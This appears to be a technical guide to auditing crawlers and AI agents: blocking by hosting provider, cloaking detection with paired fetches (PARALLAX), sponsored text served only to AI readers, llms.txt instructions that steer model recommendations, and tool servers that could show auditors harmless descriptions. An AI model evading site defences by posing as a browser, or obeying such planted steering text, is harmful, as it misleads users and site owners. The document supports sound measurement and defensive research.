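Some websites block automated visitors, so an auditor can lose part of a sample without noticing. If the auditor is testing an agent and a restaurant's site blocks it, the block is a result, because the agent's users would encounter it too. If the auditor is surveying websites with a crawler, a blocked site is missing data, and its trackers go uncounted.

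### Signals and responses

A site collects evidence about a visitor in stages.

| Signal | When the site has it | What can give a crawler away | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | On connection | An address in a data centre | Agents on a user's computer share the user's address |
| Headers | With the first request | A name that declares automation | The client can change the text |
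| Browser properties | Once the page's scripts run | A setting that automated browsers switch on | The client can alter the values |
| Behaviour | After seconds or minutes | A pointer that jumps straight to each click | Too slow to judge the first page |

In the *FP-Agent* tests, recognition based on behaviour kept improving for about three minutes. Adding browser properties cut that to about one.

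Contradictions between signals can reveal more than any single signal. Kang and colleagues describe earlier work that exposed bots because they claimed to be browsers but opened encrypted connections the way simple download programs do. Disguises can create new contradictions. Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" modes of two agent frameworks often made them easier to detect. One mode connected from data-centre addresses, and a reputation service had flagged nearly all of them for abuse.

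A site that detects a crawler may log the visit or exclude it from advertising statistics instead of blocking it. Fayolle and colleagues could tell apart almost all the visitors to their test sites, yet two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past all nine combinations of defences there. An auditor who counts only error messages can also miss visitors that were stopped. For example, one of Cloudflare's checks left ChatGPT Agent waiting indefinitely on a verification page.

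### The OpenWPM study of 2022

Krumnow, Jonker and Karsch (2022), in *Analysing and strengthening OpenWPM's reliability*, found that every way of running OpenWPM, the tool behind the 2016 web census, left recognisable traces. They then scanned 100,000 popular sites for scripts that checked for such traces. About 14% of sites had such a script on the front page, and 19% did when the scan included up to three more pages per site. Most of the scripts checked for automated browsers in general, but 356 sites had scripts that checked specifically for OpenWPM.

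To measure the effect, the researchers built a less detectable version of the browser and ran it alongside the standard one on 1,417 sites with detectors. Advertising and tracking made up almost the same share of traffic in both, but the standard version received 55,853 cookies and the less detectable one 46,736. The number of cookies that could be used for tracking fell from 5,307 in the standard version to 2,282 in the less detectable one. An auditor therefore cannot assume that detection always makes tracking look rarer.

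Of 60 peer-reviewed studies that had used OpenWPM, 46 ignored bot detection.

### Losses that follow the hosting provider

Reporting has hardly improved since. *Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) reviewed 81 crawling papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% never discussed blocking and only 5% reported a blocking rate. When a paper doesn't discuss blocking, readers can't tell whether its crawler was blocked rarely or often.

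The researchers then visited the homepages of 10,000 popular sites from a German data centre, using Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window (the latter is called headless mode). They counted a "soft block" when a server responded with an error code meaning forbidden, too many requests or unavailable. Headless Chromium received soft blocks on 15.2% of sites, compared with 6.8% to 7.2% for the other three set-ups.

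In each set-up, these percentages include more than 2,000 addresses that failed for technical reasons. Among sites that either loaded or refused, 21.5% refused headless Chromium and 10.1% refused Chromium with a window.

Most of the gap came from request headers that identify the browser as headless Chromium. The researchers revisited the sites that had blocked only this set-up, using the headers of an ordinary Chromium window instead. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (75%) allowed access.

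A site's popularity had little to do with whether it refused a crawler. Its hosting provider mattered much more:

| Provider | Sites in the sample | Refused at least one set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2,128 | 37.0% |
| Akamai | 417 | 26.4% |
| Amazon | 1,720 | 16.3% |
| Fastly | 321 | 15.6% |
| Microsoft | 162 | 14.8% |
| Google | 531 | 5.1% |

Gundelach and colleagues attribute 82% of the refusing sites to bot detection. Akamai's refusals are especially easy to mistake for ordinary server faults, because 103 of its 110 refusing sites returned error pages that did not identify a bot-detection product.

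Losses that follow the provider bias a result whenever sites on different providers behave differently. Suppose a fifth of all sites use a strict provider that refuses 40% of crawler visits, and the rest use providers that refuse 5%. Half of the sites on the strict provider send data to a certain advertising company, compared with 20% of the others. The true share is 26%, but the crawler sees too few of the sites on the strict provider:

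| Sites attempted | Sites that load | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 880 | 24.1% | 21.3–26.9% |
| 10,000 | 8,800 | 24.1% | 23.2–25.0% |
| 100,000 | 88,000 | 24.1% | 23.8–24.4% |

A larger sample narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate. The interval still contains the true value with 1,000 sites but not with 10,000. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) documents the same problem in polling, where two very large surveys had smaller margins of error than a small traditional poll but were more biased.

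Gundelach and colleagues argue that stratified sampling cannot correct the loss, because researchers do not know a site's provider before they crawl it. That seems too pessimistic, since they identified the providers of most of a million domains by looking up network addresses. An auditor can do the same, calculate a separate share for each provider and weight the results, which gives the correct 26% in the example.

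Weighting works only if the refused sites resemble the other sites on the same provider. They may not, because owners who choose stricter protection may also make different choices about advertising. If 80% of the refused sites on the strict provider sent data to the company, the true share would be 28.4%, but the weighted estimate would still be 26%. So the auditor also has to calculate how far the missing sites could shift the result.

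### A reporting checklist

Gundelach and colleagues checked each paper for the items below, except the last. They recommend that every study report at least those marked "yes".

| What to report | Papers that did | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Crawler code | 51% | |
| Collected data | 28% | |
| Crawling tool | 99% | |
| Browser and version | 46% | Yes |
| Site list, with its size and date | 58% | |
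| Crawl dates | 52% | |
| General failure rate | 46% | Yes, or the blocking rate |
| Blocking rate | 5% | Yes, or the failure rate |
| Headless or visible window | At most 53% | Yes |
| User-Agent string | 20% | |
| Request timing and limits | At most 10% | |
| Network used | 56% | |
| Measures against detection, or their absence | 32% | Yes |
| Hosting providers of the sampled sites | Not checked | Yes |

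A failure rate is a weak substitute for a blocking rate because it counts dead addresses as well as refusals, so an auditor should report both rates. For a cloud agent, the auditor can also report the browser version and network that the agent shows to a honey site.

### Refusals after the landing page

A crawler that visits only homepages misses much of the problem. *Beyond the Landing Page* compares conventional crawlers with agents on up to ten pages from each of 2,000 popular sites, visited between July and October 2026. The conventional crawlers used Chromium or Firefox and followed links in a fixed order. One agent worked mainly from the page's text and structure, while the other worked from screenshots and operated the computer's mouse and keyboard. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, directed both agents.

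On landing pages, the denial rate, the share of attempted pages that the site refused to serve, was 6.0% to 8.1% for the conventional crawlers and 5.3% to 8.1% for the agents. On sites where standard Chromium automation attempted at least six pages, its denial rate rose from 0.2% on the landing page to 10.4% on the next five. The agents' rates did not rise. The 0.2% figure is probably so low because a crawler that is turned away at the landing page finds few links to follow.

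To find the cause, the researchers changed one component at a time. Replacing the driver, the program that passes commands to the browser, with a modified version cut the rise from 10.1 percentage points to 1.8. Altering the properties the browser reports and simulating mouse movements each made little difference. Speed is an unlikely explanation, since a crawler with the modified driver moved between pages faster than the standard one but met fewer refusals. The agents' easy access therefore probably had more to do with how they controlled the browser than with how they chose pages.

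Here too, sites refused standard Chromium more often on inner pages that Cloudflare served (21.6%) than on other inner pages (4.3%).

Better access did not reveal more tracking. On the same inner pages, the crawler with the modified driver recorded 0.99 times as many tracker owners as the standard crawler. Combining the driver with altered browser properties interfered with the recording of script activity. The log was too incomplete to classify some possible fingerprinting on 83% of pages, compared with 8% for standard Chromium.

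Hidden bot checks were a poor predictor of refusals. They appeared on 17% to 24% of the agents' pages and 2% to 11% of the conventional crawlers' pages, but sites refused the agents less often. An auditor who counted these checks as blocks would have wrongly concluded that sites refused the agents more often.

None of these crawlers obeyed robots.txt, and one that did would have reached fewer pages.

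### Which trackers people meet

To get a human baseline, the researchers asked 26 people to browse 15 sites each and recorded what their browsers loaded. They then compared the organisations behind the trackers on pages that both a person and a crawler had visited, using the organisations found in the human visits as the ground truth for recall and precision.

The agents' recall was 82% and 87%, compared with 58% to 68% for the conventional crawlers, but their precision was only 48% to 49%, compared with 65% to 70%. The table applies typical values to 100 organisations that people encountered, using 82% recall and 48% precision for an agent, and 63% recall and 68% precision for a conventional crawler.

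| | Agent | Conventional crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Met by people and recorded by the crawler | 82 | 63 |
| Met by people and missed by the crawler | 18 | 37 |
| Recorded only by the crawler | 89 | 30 |
| Total recorded by the crawler | 171 | 93 |

The agent finds more of the trackers that people met than the conventional crawler does, but its total is 71% too high. The crawler's total is only 7% too low, but it missed 37 organisations and included 30 extra ones, and these errors nearly cancel out, so comparing totals alone would make it look almost perfect.

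The extra organisations are real detections, since their trackers did load in the agent's browser, and another person might have encountered some of them too. The 26 participants had 390 assignments between them and visited at least 368 different sites, so almost no site had a second visitor. The study therefore cannot show how closely two people would agree, and perfect precision may be impossible even for a human.

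Many sites load advertising scripts only after the visitor accepts cookies. In a separate crawl of 445 sites, the agent that read page text clicked on consent banners 273 times. It explicitly accepted 201 times and rejected once. Another 47 clicks were on vaguer buttons such as "OK", 23 opened the settings, and one was unclear. On the 69 sites where a comparison was possible, an average of 9.2 new third-party script domains appeared within ten seconds of a confirmed consent click, compared with 1.0 after an ordinary click that loaded a page.

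Pages with consent-management software made up 28% of the pages compared but accounted for 62% to 65% of the additional tracker organisations that agents recorded. Consent is therefore a likely cause of much of the excess. It may also affect pages where the agent clicks nothing, because the agent may have carried over consent from an earlier page. In the first two seconds on a page, the agent that read page text recorded 2.2 times as many organisations as a conventional crawler that revisited the same addresses, opening each in a fresh browser session.

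The 201 acceptances do not show that agents in general prefer tracking, because the researchers had told this agent to dismiss anything that obstructed the page, and accepting is often the quickest way to do that. Acceptance also depends on the model and the banner. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three older models with ten trials each. When a banner left the page usable, GPT-4o never accepted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash always did. When the banner blocked the page, GPT-4o accepted in eight trials and the other two in all ten. None of the models accepted a third banner, which had openly manipulative wording.

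On pages that both people and the text-reading agent visited, the median visit lasted 6.8 seconds for people and 26.6 seconds for the agent. Cutting each of the agent's recordings to the length of the matching human visit reduced its count from 1.71 times the human count to 0.95 times. For the agent that used screenshots, the ratio fell from 1.76 to 1.28.

Staying longer on a site does not in itself produce more trackers. A conventional crawler that clicked links stayed 20.9 seconds instead of 13.4 and recorded no more organisations. The extra time probably matters because it lets an agent scroll, close banners and accept cookies. The effects of time and consent overlap, so an auditor cannot add them together. Participants were paid $10 to get through 15 sites and may also have hurried, which would make the agents' excess larger than it would be over ordinary browsing.

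The human reference also depends on how participants respond to consent requests, which this study did not record. In *Beyond the Crawl*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic (2025) told their 30 participants to accept cookie banners and include login pages. Their automated crawl missed 45% of the sites where participants encountered browser fingerprinting. Participants who rejected cookies would probably have encountered less of it, which would have made the crawl's result look better.

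Similar overall rates of fingerprinting can also hide differences in technique. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, about 21% of the agents' pages showed fingerprinting, close to the 20% to 23% for participants. But scripts requested details of the graphics hardware on 17% to 20% of the participants' pages and almost never on the agents' pages, where other techniques made up the difference.

### Matching the set-up to the goal

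Access, coverage and resemblance to people are separate goals, and *Beyond the Landing Page* recommends a different set-up for each. The modified driver improved access but not coverage, while the agents improved coverage but recorded far more than people encountered. An audit of an agent adds a fourth goal, learning what that agent's own users are exposed to.

| Goal | Set-up | What to check |
|---|---|---|
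| Access to inner pages | A crawler or agent with a low denial rate in a pilot of several pages per site | Denial rate by page position and provider |
| Coverage of tracking that clicks can trigger | An agent that explores freely | A log of every click, especially on consent banners |
| Resemblance to ordinary visits | A conventional crawler or restricted agent, with human visit lengths and a fixed consent rule | Agreement with people on a subset of pages |
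| Exposure of one agent's users | The unmodified agent with its default settings | Refusals and consent choices, reported as results |

For the third goal, the consent rule should match how the people the auditor wants to describe respond to cookie banners. If 60% of them accept cookies, the auditor can accept on a random 60% of sites and reject on the rest. The study's crawls without a proxy ran from the United States, where consent banners are less common than in the European Union, so the rule may matter more in a European audit.

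Agents are also slow. The text-reading agent took a median of 3.6 minutes per site, compared with 1.1 to 2.3 for the conventional crawlers. At that pace, 10,000 sites would take one machine about 25 days. An auditor can instead send a conventional crawler to every site and an agent to a random 500, which would take the agent about 30 hours. Comparing the two on those 500 sites lets the auditor estimate how much interaction-triggered tracking the larger crawl missed.

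## Cloaking and how to separate it from ordinary change

A site that blocks an agent returns an error, which the agent can report to its user, but cloaking gives the agent no such sign. An auditor can detect cloaking only by comparing copies of the page, and many pages change so often that a simple comparison raises false alarms.

### The paired fetch

Cloaking began as a way to deceive search engines, and the word was in use by 1999. In May 2011, Wang, Savage and Voelker (*Cloak and Dagger*, 2011) searched Google for a celebrity's name and the word "twitter", and Google's preview of the eighth result showed a page about the celebrity. They clicked the result and landed on a fake antivirus page, but when they returned with a search crawler's User-Agent string, the site sent them to its harmless homepage.

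The usual test for cloaking is to download a page once as a crawler and once as a browser, then compare the copies. *Cloaking and Redirection* (2005) used this method to estimate that 3% of the pages in one set and 9% in another used some form of cloaking. In a manual check of cloaking pages from the second set, only about a third seemed designed to manipulate search rankings. Many differences are harmless, such as leaving advertising links out of the crawler's copy, which helps the search engine.

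Wu and Davison explain in *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006) that comparing one browser copy of a page with one crawler copy is not enough, because some pages change on every visit. A college homepage might feature a different professor each time, for example. They therefore took four copies of each suspicious page, alternating between browser and crawler. If the two browser copies match each other and the two crawler copies match each other, but the browser copies differ from the crawler copies, the site is probably responding to the type of visitor.

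Cloakers also learned to recognise investigators. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues obtained ten cloaking programs from underground markets, at prices from $167 to $13,188. One came with a list of more than 50 million network addresses to be shown harmless pages, including those of universities, security companies and individual researchers. An auditor working only from a university network may therefore see the harmless version of a page.

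### Why an agent's user cannot notice

*Cloaker Catcher* (2017) relied on a person seeing the cloaked page. Its browser extension compared the page on the user's screen with a copy that a server had fetched as a crawler. An agent's user usually has no page on screen to compare.

In July 2026, Time magazine began selling advertisements for AI agents to read. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, the first buyers included Ally Bank, and the ads are meant to influence what chatbots say about a brand. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, requested the same article under the names of different web clients. Requests sent as Chrome or Google's crawler returned the ordinary web page. Requests sent as the crawlers and agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity returned a plain-text version, and about a quarter of these pages had an advertisement before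 the article.

On pages with an advertisement, the advertisement took up 41% to 70% of the text by size. Time labels the advertisements as sponsored, so an agent that reads the whole page can take the sponsorship into account. But the label is only at the top, and Lane points out that systems that split pages into pieces may store the advertiser's claims without it. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* quotes Vincent Schmalbach, the developer who discovered the separate version, as saying that "the humans who read the site have no idea it exists".

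### How PARALLAX measures a difference

Chen, Chen and Karray built a system called PARALLAX to find out how common such differences are. It visits each page in one sequence:

1. It loads the page as Chrome. This is the first reference.
2. It loads the page under 15 other identities in random order, waiting two seconds between requests. These include AI agents, search crawlers, Firefox and an invented research bot.
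3. At a random point in that order, it loads the page as Chrome again. This extra visit is the null, which shows what the method reports when there is nothing to find.
4. It loads the page as Chrome a final time. This is the second reference.

In the main survey, every request came from the same program and network, and the program imitated the way Chrome opens an encrypted connection. All but one of the identities differed from Chrome only in the User-Agent string. The exception requested Markdown, a plain-text format.

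To compare two copies, PARALLAX breaks the main text of each into overlapping five-word sequences:

distance = 1 − (sequences in both texts ÷ sequences in either text)

Identical texts have a distance of 0, and texts with no sequence in common have a distance of 1. The displacement of the agent's page is then:

displacement = distance to the nearer reference − distance between the two references

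The subtraction removes the page's ordinary change. Using the nearer reference prevents a false alarm when a site updates an article halfway through the sequence, because the agent's copy will resemble either the old version or the new one.

| | Ordinary change | Different page |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the references | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agent's page to the first reference | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Agent's page to the second reference | 0.12 | 0.58 |
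| Displacement | 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 | 0.58 − 0.10 = 0.48 |

PARALLAX flags a page when its displacement exceeds a threshold, which was 0.05 in the main survey. It would flag the second page but not the first.

Displacement detects small additions poorly. If a site adds a 12-word instruction to the end of a 1,000-word article, the distance rises by only about 0.01. PARALLAX therefore also counts the words in sentences that appear in the agent's copy but in neither reference, including hidden text, and subtracts the page's usual turnover. The threshold for this count was 8 to 16 words or similar units, depending on how much the page normally changes.

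The null visit is another request from the same Chrome, so any flag on it is a false alarm. Chen, Chen and Karray set the thresholds on half of the sites so that the null visit was flagged on at most 1% of them, then applied those thresholds to the other half. The null visit comes at a random position in the sequence. If it always came straight after the first reference, the site would have less time to change than it does before the agents' visits, and the thresholds would be too low.

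Without this calibration, the survey would have been misleading. Counting every difference from the first Chrome visit flagged 7.7% to 8.9% of sites for the AI names, but it also flagged 7.2% when Chrome visited again.

PARALLAX achieved 97% recall on planted changes overall, but it found only 42% of the smallest deletions. Using one Chrome reference instead of two lowered overall recall to 77%.

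### What 4,705 sites served

The survey began with the 10,000 most popular domains on the Tranco list of 18 October 2026. Of these, 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome. Merging related domains and dropping sites that failed any of the three Chrome visits left 4,705 sites, with up to three pages from each.

| Declared identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered a page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (null visit) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
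| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Invented research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT-User (fetches pages for ChatGPT users) | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude-User (fetches pages for Claude users) | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| GPTBot (collects OpenAI's training data) | 26.2% | 4.3% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |

Sites refused requests much more often than they altered content. Depending on which of the eight AI names was used, 3.2% to 4.6% of sites altered a page, but 2.9% also did so for the invented bot. Only the difference, 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points, is specific to AI names, and part of that is harmless. For instance, some sites send known crawlers a finished page because these crawlers do not run the scripts that would build it.

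Sites refused a self-declared Googlebot about as often as ChatGPT-User, so they seem to respond mainly to well-known bot names rather than to AI in particular. Less popular sites were more selective. In a sample of 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, 20% to 22% refused crawlers that collect training data, but only 8% to 11% refused agents that fetch pages for users.

Repeating the visits four to five days later gave further evidence that the differences were real. For the AI names, 98.6% of the refusals and 90% of the alterations recurred, compared with 5 of the 41 false alarms on the null visit. A second round of visits can remove most of the remaining errors with little extra work.

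Text written only for AI readers was very rare. A language model marked 177 sites as possible cases, but most of the text was block notices and sign-in prompts. The researchers checked by hand and confirmed four sites. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a news publisher, served a bank's sponsored text to every AI name. Chen, Chen and Karray connect this case to Schmalbach's report about Time.

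A site can also change what an agent tells its user with text that it shows to everyone. This is not cloaking, and a paired comparison does not find it. About 70 sites used llms.txt, a public file addressed to language models, to tell models how to describe the site or which products to recommend. Six models answered questions with and without these instructions, which raised the share of matching answers from 50.0% to 56.9%.

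### Refusals that no published rule explains

Cloudflare and Akamai carried traffic for 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Akamai refused the invented bot 32% of the time and ChatGPT-User 45% of the time, which suggests general bot detection. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the invented bot only 0.9% of the time but ChatGPT-User 27% of the time, which suggests a rule that lists AI bots by name.

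These rules often differ from robots.txt. Only 7% of sites disallowed the agents that fetch pages for users, and 62% of those sites served them anyway. Of the refusals, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow the agent. Out of 1,000 sites, about 200 would refuse such an agent, and an auditor who read only robots.txt would miss about 175 of them.

Time's site shows the opposite mismatch. Lane found that the site's llms.txt file allowed OpenAI, Perplexity and two other companies and disallowed everyone else, yet the site served its advertising pages to Anthropic's agents.

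Many of the refusals may be aimed at impostors. PARALLAX used the name Claude-User from addresses that do not belong to Anthropic, so a site that checked the address had good reason to refuse it. To test this explanation, the researchers used Anthropic's own page-fetching tool to request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to PARALLAX. The tool retrieved 77% of them and declined to fetch another 14%, while the sites blocked only 2%.

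The refusal rates in the table are therefore upper bounds on how often sites refuse Anthropic's real agent, and the true rates are probably much lower. Some of the 77% could have been stored copies, although the tool did contact the researchers' own server directly in a test. The researchers did not test another company's tool, so the same correction may not apply to ChatGPT. Signed requests could let smaller developers prove their agents' identity without owning a published range of addresses.

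### Effects on the agent's answer

A different page matters to the user only if it leads to a different answer. Chen, Chen and Karray gave six open models 331 altered pages and 38 refused ones. For each page, the models wrote a short summary and answered a question about what the site offered, and did the same with two Chrome copies. Another model judged whether any differences between the answers would matter to a user.

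The second Chrome copy alone changed up to 25% of answers, so the researchers subtracted this effect from each result. After the subtraction, pages with missing text raised the share of changed answers by 61 to 78 percentage points, pages with replaced text by 31 to 60 points, and refused pages by 83 to 100 points.

The result for refused pages is weak evidence about harm to users, because the models had only the block notice to work from. A real agent could try another site or tell the user that it could not open the page. The results for altered pages are more worrying, because the agent cannot tell from the text that something is missing.

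### What the survey could have missed

PARALLAX compares text, so it does not detect changed pictures or link destinations. It could also miss a changed price. If a 1,000-word page lists a room at $140 for agents and $120 for people, the displacement is about 0.01. The count of added words would probably miss the change too, because PARALLAX ignores sentences that mostly match a reference. An auditor of shopping or booking agents should extract prices and compare them separately.

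The survey also skipped login, shopping-cart and search pages, where an agent does much of its work. It covered one week in October 2026, so it cannot show how quickly sites change their rules.

Leaving out sites that refused Chrome probably made refusals look rarer. In the second round, 816 of the 4,705 sites no longer gave a complete set of Chrome visits. Of those, 48% had refused AI names in the first round, well above the overall rate. Sites that were already unreliable or strict in the first round never entered the survey.

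Finally, a site could show altered pages only to agents that prove their identity. PARALLAX could not send requests from an AI company's addresses, and the check with Anthropic's tool covered only 326 pages. The figures for altered content are therefore lower bounds on this kind of cloaking.

### Finding the cause of an agent's failure

Suppose an agent reports that it cannot book a table because a restaurant's site returned an error. The site may be down for everyone, or it may be refusing the agent because of its name, network or software. The site may also have served a normal page that the agent misread. These causes call for different remedies, so the auditor should change one factor at a time to tell them apart.

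Chen, Chen and Karray did this on 1,028 sites, all of which served a full Chrome browser on the campus network:

| Software | Declared name | Sites that refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full browser | ChatGPT-User | 19.3% |
| Full browser | GPTBot | 24.8% |
| Browser without a visible window | Chrome | 12.9% |
| Simple program that runs no scripts | Chrome | 10.4% |

Both the name a program gives and the software itself affect whether it is refused. On the campus network, 61% of the simple program's refusals disappeared when it switched from an AI name to Chrome's. Using a home connection had a smaller effect, lowering the chance of refusal by about 3 percentage points.

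Sometimes a site responds to a combination of the name a visitor claims and the way it connects. Lane first tested Time's site with curl, a command-line download program, and inferred that the site blocked GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. But a Python program using the same names received the page and its advertisements. Curl also worked when it claimed to be Chrome. The site probably rejected visitors that claimed to be AI agents but opened their connections the way curl does. Lane concluded, "I was measuring curl". Testing each name with at least two unrelated programs would have exposed the mistake.

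For an audit of a real agent, these comparisons should run beside the agent and leave the agent itself unchanged:

| Comparison | What stays the same | A different result points to |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's name and the agent's name | Software and network | The declared name |
| Home connection and data centre | Software and name | The network |
| Full browser and simple program | Name and network | The software |
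| Live page and saved browser copy, both given to the agent | Agent and task | The page that the site served |

If the agent also fails on a saved copy of the page, the agent is the likely cause. This test works for reading tasks but not for tasks such as booking, which need the live site. For those, the auditor can load each page in an ordinary browser just before and just after the agent's run. With a cloud agent, the auditor cannot see the page that the agent received and may have to report the cause as undetermined. The auditor should also have the agent itself open the page, because a test client that only identifies itself as the agent may be refused where the real agent is not.

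Ignoring these causes can distort a ranking. Suppose agent A, which declares its name, completes 60 of 100 tasks, each on a different site, and agent B, which poses as Chrome, completes 75. Twenty of the sites refused A because of its name. On the other 80, both agents completed 60 tasks, or 75%. The overall scores reflect what users experience, but they don't show that B is better at the tasks. An auditor should report both the overall completion rate and the rate on the sites that didn't refuse A, because B's higher overall score comes from hiding that it is an agent.

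### Tool servers that answer auditors differently

A tool server could also cloak, by giving a known auditor harmless tool descriptions and other clients descriptions written to collect more data. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a related trick in which a server passes a security review and then replaces its descriptions. An auditor can detect such a replacement by comparing copies saved over time, but cannot use this method to detect a server that always shows the auditor the same harmless version.

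A difference between the answers two clients receive does not prove deception, because servers already have innocent reasons to treat clients differently. *MCP server supports client capabilities* (Ackerman, 2025) describes server software that adapts its tools to the client the user specifies, partly because the coding program Cursor limits the length of tool names. *Dynamic tool registration based on MCP client capabilities* (mattpodwysocki, 2026) is a code change that made a server offer certain fallback tools only to clients with "claude" in their name.

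In their survey of remote servers, Wang, Zhu and colleagues requested the list of tools twice from each server that showed support for the July 2026 revision of MCP (127 of the 1,000 in October). They changed only whether the client declared that it could handle requests for user input, then compared the tool names. This paired test checks whether a server adapts to what a client can do. It was not designed to detect special treatment of auditors, and it would miss a changed description under the same tool name.

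The PARALLAX design could fill this gap. The following procedure is a proposal that still needs testing:

1. Record the requests that a common client sends to a server the auditor runs, so that the auditor can reproduce them exactly.
2. Send the target server those requests under the common client's name, as the first reference.
3. Send the same requests under the name of a research scanner, and send a null request under the common client's name. Choose the order of these two at random.
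4. Repeat the common client's requests as the second reference.
5. Compare the tools' names, descriptions and parameters, and then the results of harmless read-only calls.

The null is needed even for descriptions, because the ones a live server returns may vary more than the ones in the registry, for example when some of its machines are running an older version. In Bharti's data, as Afsar notes, only 8.6% of servers rewrote their registry description in 89 days, so a change to one within a minute should be extremely rare. Results of calls will vary more than either kind of description, since the results of a search for free tables can change at any moment.

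A second set of visits should keep the same name but change the network, comparing a home connection with the university's. A server that requires a login may also recognise the account, so the auditor would need two similar accounts, only one of them openly linked to the research group.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 servers treat auditors differently, and the test finds all 5 but has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It will flag about 15 servers, 10 of them wrongly. If repeat visits confirm real and false cases at the same rates as in the PARALLAX survey, about 4.5 real cases and 1.2 false ones will remain. The auditor can then check each remaining case by hand for an innocent explanation, such as a limit on the length of tool names.

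A server could give both clients the same response but forward only the ordinary client's data to another company, so comparing responses is not enough to rule out different treatment. To detect this, the auditor can give each client its own canary email address. If unrelated companies write only to the ordinary client's addresses across several accounts, the server is probably treating the two clients differently.

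## Comparing behaviour with privacy policies and access rules

A recording may show that a booking agent sent a phone number to an advertising company. To find out whether that broke a promise, the auditor has to compare the recording with what the agent's provider had published at the time. The auditor also has to check the agent's behaviour against robots.txt and any other rules that websites had set for automated visitors at the time.

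### Turning a policy into something testable

A testable statement has five parts: who sends the data, what kind of data it is, who receives it, for what purpose, and under what condition. "We share your email address with the restaurant to confirm your booking" contains all five; the condition is that the user has made a booking. "We may share information with partners to improve our services" leaves the data, the recipient and the condition open, so almost any data flow would fit it.

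The auditor first has to find the whole policy. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied six US chatbot developers and found that each spread its policy over several documents, with at least six for OpenAI. The researchers followed links from each main policy, then opened an account with each chatbot to collect the documents linked from its sign-up pages and settings. An auditor who reads only the main policy could report a data flow as undisclosed when a help page describes it.

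The auditor must also compare the agent's behaviour with the policy in force on the day of the run. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found 22 versions of OpenAI's policy between February 2021 and June 2025, or a new one about every two and a half months. A six-month audit could span three versions, so the auditor should save a copy of the policy with each round of tests.

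### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose the policy of TableMate, the invented booking extension, contains this sentence: "We share your email address with the restaurant to confirm your booking and usage data with service providers, but we never give your phone number to advertisers." The auditor records four flows:

| Recorded flow | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Email address to the restaurant, during a booking | Clear disclosure | The data, recipient and purpose all match |
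| Conversation title to an analytics company | Vague disclosure | "Usage data" and "service providers" might cover it, but few users would expect it |
| Home address to a taxi company | Omission | Nothing in the sentence covers the data or the recipient |
| Phone number to an advertising company | Contradiction | The sentence rules it out |

The result can change with the task. If the user had asked only for the restaurant's opening hours, there would be no booking to confirm, and sending the email address would fall outside the disclosure. Purpose is harder to test because the auditor can check only whether the task needed the address, not what the restaurant later does with it.

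A contradiction between the policy and the agent's behaviour is the easiest finding to defend. An omission from the policy is weaker evidence of a broken promise, unless the policy claims to be complete, for example with the words "we share only the following". Whether a disclosure is vague is a matter of judgement, so two people should label these cases independently and the auditor should publish how often they agreed.

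### What 5,286 GPTs disclosed

Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, compared behaviour with privacy policies for GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT. They combined their own crawl from April 2024 with an existing dataset, for a total of 343,122 GPTs. Only 8,192 (2.4%) had an Action that could send data to an outside service. They could reliably extract the parameters of 5,286 of these and dropped the other 2,906. Developers who write unusual specifications may also write worse policies, so dropping these GPTs may have made the results too favourable.

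Three researchers labelled 300 parameters using a list of 83 categories of personal data. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.59 for the first 100 parameters. After they clarified their instructions, it was 0.84 for the other 200. One early disagreement was whether a field named "user_input" could capture a whole conversation. They then trained a classifier on 775 labelled parameters. Its average F1 score across categories was 0.87, compared with 0.61 for GPT-4o.

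The classifier marked 15,392 of the 44,102 parameters (35%) as able to carry sensitive or personal data. A third of these were web addresses or language settings, which are often harmless. Without them, the share falls to 23%. The largest category, with 5,083 parameters, was fields that could receive the user's prompt or the conversation.

Carrillo and colleagues then compared each GPT's parameters with the linked privacy policies:

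| Disclosure | Meaning | GPTs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The policy explicitly covers every type of personal data | 792 (15%) |
| Partial | It covers some types, or only in general terms | 2,258 (43%) |
| Broken | It covers none of them, or there is no usable policy | 2,004 (38%) |
| Not analysed | The policy is not in English | 232 (4%) |

The 15% is a share of GPTs, many of which used the same privacy policy, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of policies. The figure also overstates disclosure, because 753 of the 792 GPTs with complete disclosure had no parameters for personal data and so had nothing to disclose. The other 39 could send personal data and disclosed all of it. The study's counts imply that about 3,900 GPTs could send such data, so these 39 were about 1% of them.

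Part of the reason is a strict definition, under which a GPT that relied on its parent company's general policy counted as partial at best, even if that policy was accurate. The "broken" group also combines two failures. The researchers had usable policy text for 3,400 GPTs, which suggests that about 1,650 of the 2,004 GPTs in this group had no usable policy and only about 350 had one that left out every relevant type of data. Some developers linked to pages unrelated to their product, and 142 of these links went to the Canadian government's website.

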